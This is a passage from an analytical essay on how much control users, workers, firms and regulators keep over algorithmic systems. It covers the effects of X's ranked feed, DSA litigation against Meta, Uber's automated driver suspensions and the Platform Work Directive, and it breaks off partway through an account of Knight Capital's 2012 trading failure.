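Every effect in the first column except the last is statistically significant, and none in the second column is. Turning on the ranking moved people's opinions to the right but did not change which party they supported, and turning it off did not move opinions back. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

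A likely explanation is the change in which accounts people followed. People who switched the ranking on began to follow more conservative political activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. At the end of the experiment, those feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Switching back would therefore not have restored their earlier feed. The estimate is imprecise, because only a minority of participants ran the browser extension that recorded their feeds. But it fits the other half of the experiment, in which people who switched the ranking off kept following much the same accounts.

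Gauthier and colleagues describe an earlier study in which academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 American election. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their attitudes. The X experiment also found no effect on attitudes from switching ranking off, but it did find an effect from switching it on, which the Meta study did not test. The X results may not hold on Facebook.

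### Why the residual effect is unknown

The residual effect is the share of a system's effect that remains after its removal. Among people who started on the chronological feed and stayed there, 19.6 per cent thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 23.4 per cent of those who started on the ranked feed and stayed, and 22.4 per cent of those who started on the ranked feed and left. If the chronological users show what the others would have thought without any ranking, the residual effect would be (22.4 − 19.6) ÷ (23.4 − 19.6), or about 0.74.

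That assumption is weak because the researchers randomised only the feed people used during the experiment. People had settled on their earlier feed by choosing it or by leaving the default alone. The chronological users were older and better educated, and more of them used X for serious news. Some may also have used the ranked feed in the past. If 21.4 per cent of the ranked-feed users would have held this belief without ever seeing a ranked feed, the residual effect would be 0.5. If the true figure were 22.4 per cent, the effect would be 0. The drop from 23.4 to 22.4 per cent could also be due to chance.

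After Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits, switching the algorithm on still had an effect that switching it off did not. They acknowledge that the groups may differ in unrecorded ways. For example, someone who seeks out a chronological feed may want more control over what she reads, and may react differently when she loses it.

Measuring the residual effect would require running the three-group experiment described earlier on people opening their first account. Until someone does this, there is good reason to expect a residual effect on X, but not enough evidence to estimate its size.

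### What the ranking pursues

Engagement ranking treats a reaction to a post as a sign that the user wanted to see it. Milli and colleagues tested this by asking users. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the ten posts at the top of the ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They showed each user these posts in a mixed order and asked whether the user wanted to see more like each one.

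Overall, users rated posts from the ranked feed 0.06 standard deviations higher than posts from the chronological feed. But they rated the ranked feed's political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those posts expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Reading posts from the ranked feed also left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the ranking served the owner's goal while showing users political posts that they said they wanted less.

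The gap may be larger than this comparison suggests. In the X experiment, ranking changed whom people followed, so it had already partly shaped the chronological feed that Milli and colleagues used as a baseline. However, their participants were paid online workers who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated twenty posts in a row, which is unlike ordinary scrolling.

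Milli and colleagues also reordered the posts in each user's feed according to her own answers, to simulate a feed whose goal she had set. The reordered feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out posts from her political opponents. Posts attacking those opponents were about as common as before. Users who controlled their feeds might therefore make them calmer and more one-sided. This would be a gain in control, even if it were bad for public debate. The one-sidedness might be partly an artefact, because each feed was drawn from only about twenty posts, and few of these may have been civil posts from the other side.

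Owners have a much better way to get what they want. They show different versions of the ranking to random groups of users and keep the version that brings people back. In effect, they run the intervention test on themselves, because staff change what the software optimises for and users' behaviour changes as a result. The outside experiment on X and Twitter's internal experiments both found that ranking increases engagement.

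It is less clear that an owner has chosen a feed's politics. In 2023, a given position in X's ranked feed was 20 per cent more likely to show a conservative post than the same position in the chronological feed, and 3 per cent more likely to show a liberal one. Posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less likely to appear. The slant could reflect the preferences of Elon Musk, who had bought the company the year before, or it could be a by-product of ranking by engagement. An earlier study, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, under different owners. To show that an owner set the slant, an investigator would need a record of someone asking for the change and data on the feed from before and after. Outsiders rarely get either, because platforms can change their ranking at any time without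 telling anyone.

Other people could set the goal if the software let them. In a separate experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in participants' feeds, which changed how participants felt about the opposing party.

### The right to another feed

EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) describes three articles of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) that give users some control over recommender systems. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data such as what a user has watched. Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users reach that choice "directly and easily" from where they see the posts. Article 25 prohibits designs that manipulate users or impair their ability to decide freely.

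Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but neither kept that setting when users closed the app or moved to another section. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, which owns both platforms. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*) and to make the option easier to find in several parts of the apps. In *Ineffective by design*, Fabbri quotes the judges' view that making people choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users’ autonomy".

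Meta argued that any order should lapse after the Dutch election on 29 October, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. As Fabbri notes, the two arguments together meant that Meta would never have had to comply. The appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling and much sooner than it had said was possible.

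The redesign, however, came ten weeks too late for the election. Bits of Freedom had argued that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026). A court that wanted to protect that vote did not control the outcome, even though its view prevailed and Meta eventually obeyed.

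The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026), issued on 10 March, upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of disobedience at €100,000 a day. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. In that appeal, Meta had stopped contesting the finding that it had broken the DSA, though it still disagreed and planned to argue the point in full proceedings. Meta has since gone to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will decide whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. If Meta wins, Dutch users may lose their lasting choice.

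Checking whether Meta had obeyed was also difficult. Bits of Freedom needed months of testing to conclude, in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026), that Meta now seems to comply with every order. Two months after many users had received the new design, at least 4 per cent still had the old one. Meta also shows different versions of its apps to different people to see which works best, so a tester who saw the wrong screen couldn't tell whether it was a breach of the order, a bug or an experiment.

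Dutch users have gained some control over their Instagram feeds by the intervention test. Before January, choosing a chronological feed worked only until the user closed the app, but now the choice persists. Users still can't tell Instagram to rank posts by whether they would be glad to have read them.

YouTube users have a weaker version of the same choice, according to a complaint that EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, sent to the Belgian regulator in March 2026. To stop recommendations based on profiling, users have to turn off their viewing history, and YouTube doesn't explain on any screen that the setting does this. Turning it off takes at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app. The home page then goes blank except for an invitation to turn the history back on, which takes two clicks. These are a campaign group's allegations, but anyone with an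 account can count the steps. LinkedIn offers the choice in a menu at the top of the feed.

### What regulators have achieved

Large platforms began to introduce feeds without profiling in the summer of 2023. It took about two and a half more years, and a legal case brought by a private group, to make users' choice of feed persist on Facebook and Instagram in one country. The European Commission, the DSA's main enforcer for platforms of this size, still has not said in detail what an easily accessible choice should look like.

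The Commission has since addressed what the feed is designed to do, as well as the choice of feed. On 10 July 2026 it provisionally concluded that the "addictive" design of Facebook and Instagram violates the DSA. NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reports that Meta must change key features or face a fine that could run into billions of euros. The Commission objects to highly personalised recommendations, among other features. If it forces Meta to change them and people then scroll less, regulators will have shown that they can alter the feed's objective, which the provisional finding does not yet show.

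In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 48 US states and several other jurisdictions that its platforms had harmed children, according to Netkwesties' *Meta betaalt miljarden in Trump-land en past apps aan*. The settlement will let users under 18 choose a feed without personalisation and will set a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. Helen Vossen of Utrecht University doubts that the feed option will make much difference, because she expects young people to prefer the ranked feed.

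### How many people use the choice

*Contesting personalized recommender systems* reports a survey of 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. About 20 per cent said they would opt out of personalised recommendations, and Germans were especially likely to say so. People often don't do what they say they would in surveys, and they may be especially unlikely to opt out if it takes seven steps.

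The nearest figure for actual use comes from the X experiment, where 24 per cent of participants already had the chronological feed. This is close to the survey's figure, but the participants were active American users who reported their own setting, and switching on X took one tap. There seem to be no public figures for how many Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram have switched since January. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research that would cover, among other things, how often people use these options.

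Low use of the chronological feed could mean that people like the ranked feed, that they don't know about the chronological one, or that they tried to switch and gave up. Because Meta had to change its apps only for Dutch users, researchers with access to the data could compare the Netherlands with Belgium. If the share of people on the chronological feed rose after January in the Netherlands but not in Belgium, the old design had been stopping some users from getting what they wanted.

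### Leaving the app

A user who dislikes both feeds can leave the platform, alone or with everyone else. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) estimated the monetary value that American college students place on each kind of exit. They repeatedly asked TikTok users whether they would deactivate their accounts for four weeks for a given sum, varying the sum until they found roughly the lowest each user would accept. A computer would set the actual offer at random, so users could not gain by exaggerating.

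On average, students wanted $55 to leave while everyone else stayed. They wanted $39 if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to leave for money. They were willing to *pay* $24 on average to have every participant's account deactivated, including their own. For Instagram, they wanted $47 and $37 in the first two cases and would pay $6 in the third.

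The averages hide a lot of disagreement, since only 60 per cent of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to leave. The researchers also asked about maps apps, which people wanted to keep even if everyone else would lose them too, so a general dislike of phones doesn't explain the result. The researchers' policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a product they wished did not exist.

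The average user would still have wanted $39, the middle figure, to quit TikTok after other students had left, so the app's value did not come only from their presence. A group that agreed to quit together would therefore keep losing members to the app, and Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that coordination alone would keep users off it.

The TikTok figures come from 371 users, all students and three-quarters of them women. Only 57 per cent of the users asked had agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the app more. The campus-wide deactivation never happened, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of it happening at 45 per cent on average. When asked a simpler question, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, compared with 57 per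 cent for Instagram. A four-week break for a whole campus may appeal to people who would not want to abolish the app.

These prices are for the whole platform, not the ranking. Someone who moves to a chronological feed on Instagram keeps her friends, messages and invitations, so she can switch on her own and lose little socially. Whether users have an alternative therefore depends on whether they want to avoid the ranking or leave the app.

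### Scoring the feed

The evidence is too thin for scores between 0 and 1, so the table uses words, with the grade of the evidence in brackets.

| Party and goal | Reversibility | Goal-setting | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: posts she would choose on reflection | Unknown. Ranking can be easy to turn off, but its effects may last (caution) | Low. She can choose a feed but not what the ranking pursues (reasonable) | Medium for leaving the ranking, low for leaving the app alone (caution) |
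| Owner: time spent in the app | High. It runs both kinds of feed and can change either within months (reasonable) | High. It tests rankings on users and keeps those that work (reasonable) | Medium. A chronological feed probably holds attention less well (caution) |
| Regulator: a real choice of feed for users | Low. It can require a second feed but not undo what the first has done (caution) | Medium. Meta obeyed the Dutch order, but late and in one country (reasonable) | Unknown. Rival platforms might or might not offer a better choice (insufficient) |

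If the lowest score decides, the table flags the user and the regulator but not the owner.

A defender of ranked feeds could accept every entry and still deny that users have lost control. Sorting thousands of posts is tedious, and users may have delegated it willingly, as our depot manager does when she lets a program plan her mornings. On X, they could leave the ranked feed with one tap, but three-quarters of the participants had not. Users rated the ranked posts slightly better overall, and seven weeks of ranking changed their opinions only a little. Newspapers also filtered the news, so it is unclear how much control readers had before ranked feeds.

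This is a good account of how people choose cat videos, and perhaps most of what they watch. It fits X and Instagram in the Netherlands better than YouTube, where users who want to choose for themselves again have to find an unlabelled setting and accept a blank home page. It is least convincing for politics. Users say they like the political posts in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed, and a user who returns to the chronological feed may find it full of accounts that the ranking led her to follow.

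The defence also assumes that people who stay on the default have chosen it. A platform could test this by asking new users which feed they want, with neither option selected in advance, and asking them again a year later. If three-quarters picked the ranked feed both times, the claim that they had delegated the job would be much stronger.

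## Algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to do some or all of a manager's work, such as assigning jobs, checking them and deciding who may keep working. A courier who ignores her dispatch app for a week earns nothing from it, so she loses far more than someone who ignores a social media feed she dislikes for a week.

A courier wants decent pay for hours that suit her. Her line manager, if she has one, wants to choose and direct staff as he thinks best. The firm wants cheap and reliable labour. Regulators want a person to consider each case properly before anyone loses their livelihood.

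### How a platform manages its drivers

Uber assigns trips by "batched matching", which drivers challenged in one of the Dutch lawsuits summarised in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The software collects requests for a few seconds and matches them together. Suppose driver A is two minutes from the first passenger and three from the second, while driver B is four minutes from the first and nine from the second. If the software sends A to the first passenger, the two passengers wait 2 + 9, or 11 minutes in total. If it sends A to the second, they wait 3 + 4, or 7 minutes. Driver A therefore misses the nearest job even though nobody is penalising her, but she cannot tell from her screen whether somebody is.

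The software also quotes the passenger a fare before the trip. Where it calculates the driver's pay separately, the company's share can vary from trip to trip. After the trip, passengers rate the driver, and a driver with a low average can lose her account. Other rules are meant to detect fraud. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, mentions needless detours that raise the fare and trips that a driver accepts without intending to complete.

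The threat of suspension affects even drivers who are never suspended. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) draw on Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries. Drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A researcher who only counted refusals might wrongly conclude that these drivers were happy with the rides the app offered them.

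### Beyond the platforms

Software also manages people in ordinary firms. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of such software, from allocating shifts to punishing poor performance. In the United States, 90 per cent said their firms had at least one of these tools, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan.

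These rates are high partly because the definition is broad. A shop that only records its staff's hours electronically counts as an adopter. Tools that evaluate workers are a better sign that software is taking over a manager's judgement. In the four European countries, 35 per cent of firms had them, compared with 11 per cent in Japan. Use was more extensive in American firms, where more than three-quarters of managers reported at least ten of the 15 uses.

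Sixty per cent of managers said algorithmic management tools had improved their decisions, which the OECD attributes partly to managers having more autonomy. But 27 per cent said they couldn't follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable when one was wrong. Those managers may have lost real authority even if they feel more autonomous.

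The survey asked only managers, who reported that almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives. In a Finnish survey described by FEPS, a European think tank, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them about algorithms or felt they could influence how the algorithms were used. The surveys covered different countries, so their results don't contradict each other, but a firm can consult its workers without letting them change anything.

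### Dismissal by software

Uber told four drivers that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. The drivers sued under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With some exceptions, Article 22 prohibits decisions that significantly affect a person if they are based solely on automated processing.

According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber replied that its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required the reviewers to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, reports that a lower court had accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

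On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers to hear their side. WageIndicator adds that the reviewers worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures for cases where talking to a suspended driver had settled whether to close the account. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver first, which made real human involvement plausible.

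The court was right to ask what the reviewers did rather than what the protocol told them to do. But an interview is weak evidence of control, because an interviewer who had already decided, or who had no power to restore the account, would have left the same record. Better evidence would be how many flagged accounts the reviewers restored, and whether they restored the right ones. Uber could find out by mixing invented cases of innocent drivers into the reviewers' work.

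The court decided two linked cases on the same day, one against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Drivers from London wanted to know how the companies' software matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The court granted most of their requests. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their approximate weights, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. They could not refuse all explanation by citing trade secrets.

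Metikoš objects that the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. A firm that adds a genuine human reviewer may no longer have to explain the score that reviewer relies on. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it to decide what to do.

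In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order the drivers had won and imposed a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found that no human had been involved when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent removals and says its fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

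The 126 do not include drivers who were suspended and later cleared, and there might be many of them. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and covers only one state, but if its results are typical, a reviewer who approved every flag would make many mistakes.

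The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) says that Uber has stopped the violations, so drivers and regulators seem to have changed how the system treats people. However, the French drivers whose complaint started the case filed it in 2020, about six years before the fine.

### Managers who overrule the software

The court assumes that a reviewer with real power to overrule the software protects the people the software evaluates. Overruling the software does not necessarily improve decisions, however, and the evidence from hiring is discouraging.

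Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, with green the most promising, but managers could still hire whom they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 15 per cent longer. The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over an available one with a higher rating. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner.

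This could have happened because those managers faced unusual local conditions, so Hoffman and colleagues also looked at green applicants whom a manager had first passed over and later hired. These workers stayed longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them. Managers might also have been choosing people who worked harder but left earlier. The output data, which were available for some of the workers, showed no evidence of this. The most likely explanation is that managers often overruled the test because they were mistaken or biased.

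Other studies suggest that whether overriding software helps depends on what the person knows. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override software that decided which products to stock. Overriding reduced profitability by almost 6 per cent on average, but it helped with products whose sales were still growing, for which past data were a poor guide. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied an American child welfare office where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault.

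In the hiring study, managers who overruled the test had a lot of control over whom they hired. This left their firms, which wanted workers who stayed, with less control. If a firm makes the test binding, the manager loses control and the firm gains some, while the applicant may gain or lose. The poor retention that resulted from managers' discretion is therefore not evidence that control is worthless.

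Control can also be worth having even when it makes decisions worse on average. A manager who is usually wrong to overrule the software may still be the only person who notices when it breaks, as the child welfare staff did. A firm could keep most of this protection with fewer mistaken overrides by letting managers overrule the test a limited number of times a year, requiring a written reason each time, and comparing the results. But it can't justify discretion by assuming that people judge better than software.

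### Pay and the power to leave

A worker who cannot overrule the software may still be able to find better work elsewhere. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) studies Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where employers pay people to do small tasks online. Workers there can switch to another employer's task in seconds, so one would expect employers who pay badly to lose their workers.

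Dube and colleagues analysed a large set of posted tasks and reanalysed five experiments that had randomly varied the pay. Both methods gave an estimate of around 0.1 for the responsiveness of labour supply to pay, so an employer who cuts pay by 10 per cent loses only about 1 per cent of the work.

Economic theory shows how much power this could give an employer. To get slightly more work, an employer who pays everyone the same rate must raise pay for all of it. If *w* is the wage and *ε* is the responsiveness, an extra unit of work costs *w* × (1 + 1/*ε*). The employer gains by expanding until that cost equals the value *v* of the extra work, so the most profitable wage is:

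*w* = *v* × *ε* ÷ (1 + *ε*)

When *ε* is 0.1, this comes to about 9p for every £1 of value. Real employers may pay more because they want careful work or have never calculated the least they could pay. The figure is therefore an upper limit on employers' power, not an estimate of what workers lose.

Drivers respond much more to changes in pay. In *Uber versus Taxi*, Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2021) offered randomly chosen Uber drivers in Boston temporary contracts that let them keep more of each fare. They estimated a responsiveness of about 1.2, meaning that drivers worked about 12 per cent more when their pay rose by 10 per cent. But a driver who works longer in a better-paid week may just be moving hours from an ordinary one, so her response doesn't show that she could leave for good if Uber cut her pay permanently.

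It is also easy to start driving, which limits what drivers as a group can gain from a pay rise. In *Pricing in Designed Markets*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle studied what happened when Uber raised fares in American cities. Drivers' hourly earnings rose at first but returned to about their former level within roughly eight weeks, because drivers worked more hours and spent a larger share of those hours without a passenger. A company that lets everyone work whenever they like therefore can't lastingly raise drivers' hourly pay through fares alone, even if it wants to.

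Many drivers would not want to give up the freedom to choose their hours. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, estimated that Uber drivers gained more than twice as much from flexible hours as they would have from less flexible ones. Low pay can therefore reflect drivers' preference for flexibility over higher pay, as well as a lack of better jobs.

Oxford researchers Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, tested how a change in Uber's software affected pay, using data on about 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers who had obtained their own records from the company. In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which varies fares and drivers' pay from trip to trip. Average earnings, before costs and adjusted for inflation, fell from just over £22 an hour to just over £19. Uber's average share of the fare rose from about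 25 to 29 per cent, and on some trips it took more than half.

Uber said that it did not recognise the figures and that thousands of drivers continued to choose its app. Their choice is weak evidence against the findings, because drivers would also stay if they had nowhere better to go. The drivers in the study were volunteers, and comparing earnings before and after 2023 can't separate the effect of the new pricing from other changes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers. Competition between drivers is less likely to explain the rise in Uber's share, since Uber sets that share.

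Dynamic pricing is the subject of a collective lawsuit covering drivers in seven countries. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* argues that Uber's software unlawfully decides which trips drivers get and what they earn, without any human involvement. Economists hired by the claimants estimated that 66.7 per cent of British drivers in their data lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. Their preliminary estimate for the Netherlands was that 48 per cent of drivers earned less per hour, so about half did not. The complaint that pay is unpredictable could still apply to every driver, since a driver who can't tell how her behaviour affects her pay can't plan for a given income.

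### Log-offs and refused jobs

Some drivers have tried to raise fares by logging off together, so that the software registers a shortage. Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, interviewed Uber drivers and read their online forums, and found drivers agreeing to do this. In 2019 the television station WJLA filmed drivers doing it at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. The drivers switched off their apps for a minute or two as planes landed, watched the price climb, and logged back on.

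The trick depends on nearly every driver joining in. Suppose 20 drivers are waiting and the fare will rise by $10 if all of them log off. A driver who stays logged on may get a passenger at once at the ordinary fare, while the others lose a job or have to wait longer. The trick works best where drivers can see one another, as in an airport car park.

Couriers for the American delivery company DoorDash formed a group called #DeclineNow, whose campaign people could join from anywhere. Members urged one another to refuse any job that paid less than $7, hoping that the software would raise the pay for refused orders. They reported that it did, but nobody compared similar towns with and without the campaign. DoorDash also gave couriers who accepted at least 70 per cent of offers priority for some work, so those who refused too many could lose income.

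If these accounts are accurate, drivers influenced individual prices and got what they wanted in those moments, but they did not change the rule that set the prices. The software already paid more when fewer people were available, and the drivers exploited that rule until the company adjusted it.

Public criticism was more effective in changing a pay rule. In July 2019 a *New York Times* reporter who had worked as a courier described how DoorDash used customers' tips to cover part of the pay it had guaranteed couriers. Within days the company said it would change its pay model. Customers had threatened to stop using DoorDash, and they could leave far more easily than couriers could.

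### When platforms change or leave

When a platform leaves a city, the city can find out how reversible its adoption was. Uber and Lyft withdrew from Austin, Texas, in May 2016, after voters chose to keep rules requiring fingerprint checks for drivers. Hampshire, Simek and colleagues (2017) surveyed people who had used the two services. About two-fifths had mostly switched to other ride-hailing apps, a similar share to private cars, and only about 3 per cent to public transport.

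Austin could therefore do without Uber and Lyft, but new apps replaced them within weeks and managed drivers in much the same way. The two companies returned a year later, after the Texas legislature overrode the city's rules.

Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a courier for the delivery company Glovo was an employee, and a law that took effect in August 2021 presumed the same of other delivery couriers. Deliveroo left the country that November, so its couriers lost the app and the income from it. Glovo stayed but resisted the law, and did not move its couriers to employment contracts until 2025. The contracts gave couriers rights against their employer, but software still assigned their deliveries.

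Denmark made a fuller change. Uber left in 2017 after a new law required taximeters, and returned in 2025 by working with an established taxi company. Licensed taxis had survived in the meantime, which gave the government an alternative to Uber.

Regulators can also change a rule and then lose control of its effect. New York City sets minimum pay for ride-hailing trips by dividing a target rate by the share of time drivers spend carrying passengers. If the target is $1 for each minute of work and drivers carry passengers half the time, a trip must pay at least $2 a minute. If they carry passengers 60 per cent of the time, the minimum falls to $1.67. In 2024 Uber and Lyft began locking drivers out of their apps when demand was low. Locked-out drivers no longer counted as working, so the measured share rose. The city wanted drivers to earn more for their waiting time, but some were left waiting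 without being able to work.

None of these cases provides an estimate of the residual effect, because nobody compared workers' pay, skills or hours with those of workers in a similar place that never had the platform.

### Europe's new rules

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is meant to give workers more control without removing the software that manages them. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The Directive presumes they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform can prove otherwise. It also gives them rights against automated management whether or not they count as employees.

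Only a human may suspend or dismiss someone. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, including the case Metikoš worried about, where a person decides with the help of a score. The worker can then ask for a review, and the company must reply in writing within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the company may not punish them for doing so. This last rule addresses a problem in Polish job centres, where some managers discouraged advisers from changing the program's categories.

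These rights are strongest for single decisions. A courier can contest her suspension, but she can't require the company to give breaks any weight when it assigns jobs. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before making substantial changes to their systems, but they don't have to accept the advice. A company could also meet the rule on dismissals with another symbolic reviewer, and someone would then have to prove that the reviewer was only symbolic.

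Most workers can't yet use these rights. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and only four did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Simet and Bacciarelli had named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before the deadline, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, indicates that the fourth was Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Outside the four, a driver generally can't enforce the Directive against a private company until her government writes it into law.

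### Scoring managed work

If we judge each party by its lowest score, the worker is flagged and the firm is not. The manager's row has too many gaps to tell whether to flag the manager. No study described here compares workers' control with the control they had under human dispatchers, so the table can't show that they have lost any. Brackets again show the grade of the evidence.

| Party and goal | Reversibility | Goal-setting | Alternatives |
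|---|---|---|---|
| Worker: decent pay for hours she chooses | Low. She can't withdraw the software, and if the platform leaves, her job goes too (caution) | Low. She can refuse a job and sometimes raise a fare, but not change the pay rule (reasonable) | Low for online tasks, perhaps medium for driving (caution) |
| Line manager: staff he judges best | Unknown. Nobody has tested how well managers do after the software is withdrawn (insufficient) | Medium. He can overrule the software where the firm allows it, but may not follow its logic (caution) | Unknown. Other employers may use similar tools (insufficient) |
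| Firm: cheap and reliable labour | Medium. Glovo changed its contracts, but slowly, and kept its software (caution) | High. It sets prices, ratings and the rules for suspension (reasonable) | Medium. It can use human dispatchers or work with taxi companies, probably at a higher cost (caution) |
| Regulator: no dismissal without a real human decision | Medium. It can make a platform change or leave, but may not get the earlier trade back (caution) | Medium. Uber has stopped the violations, but the fine took about six years (reasonable) | Medium. Licensed taxis survived in Denmark, while similar apps filled the gap in Austin (caution) |

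## Automated trading

An Uber driver can contest a suspension for months, but a firm whose trading software goes wrong may have only minutes to save itself.

On a modern stock exchange, people and programs trade by sending orders to a computer. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better, and it stays open until someone accepts it or the sender cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. Market-makers are firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the gap between the two prices, called the spread. If a market-maker offers to buy a share at £9.99 and sell it at £10.01, it makes 2p whenever one investor sells to it and another buys from it.

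Speed is profitable because these offers go out of date. Suppose some news makes the share worth £10.05. The market-maker sends a message to cancel its offer to sell at £10.01, while other firms send orders to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so if a rival's order gets there first, the market-maker loses 4p a share, even if everyone saw the news at the same moment. Market-makers cover such losses by charging ordinary investors a wider spread.

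A trader wants to make the trades she intends, her firm wants profit without taking more risk than it has chosen, and the exchange wants business. Regulators want fair and orderly markets, and the investing public wants to trade cheaply at prices that reflect what shares are worth.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in updating its software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, reconstructs what happened.

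Knight's order router split each large order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded so the router would stop once it had filled the large order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept trading indefinitely if anyone had switched it on.

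In July 2012 Knight installed code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. On 1 August the setting activated the new feature on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. The router made four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

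Knight had a chance to prevent this. From about 8 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9.30, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

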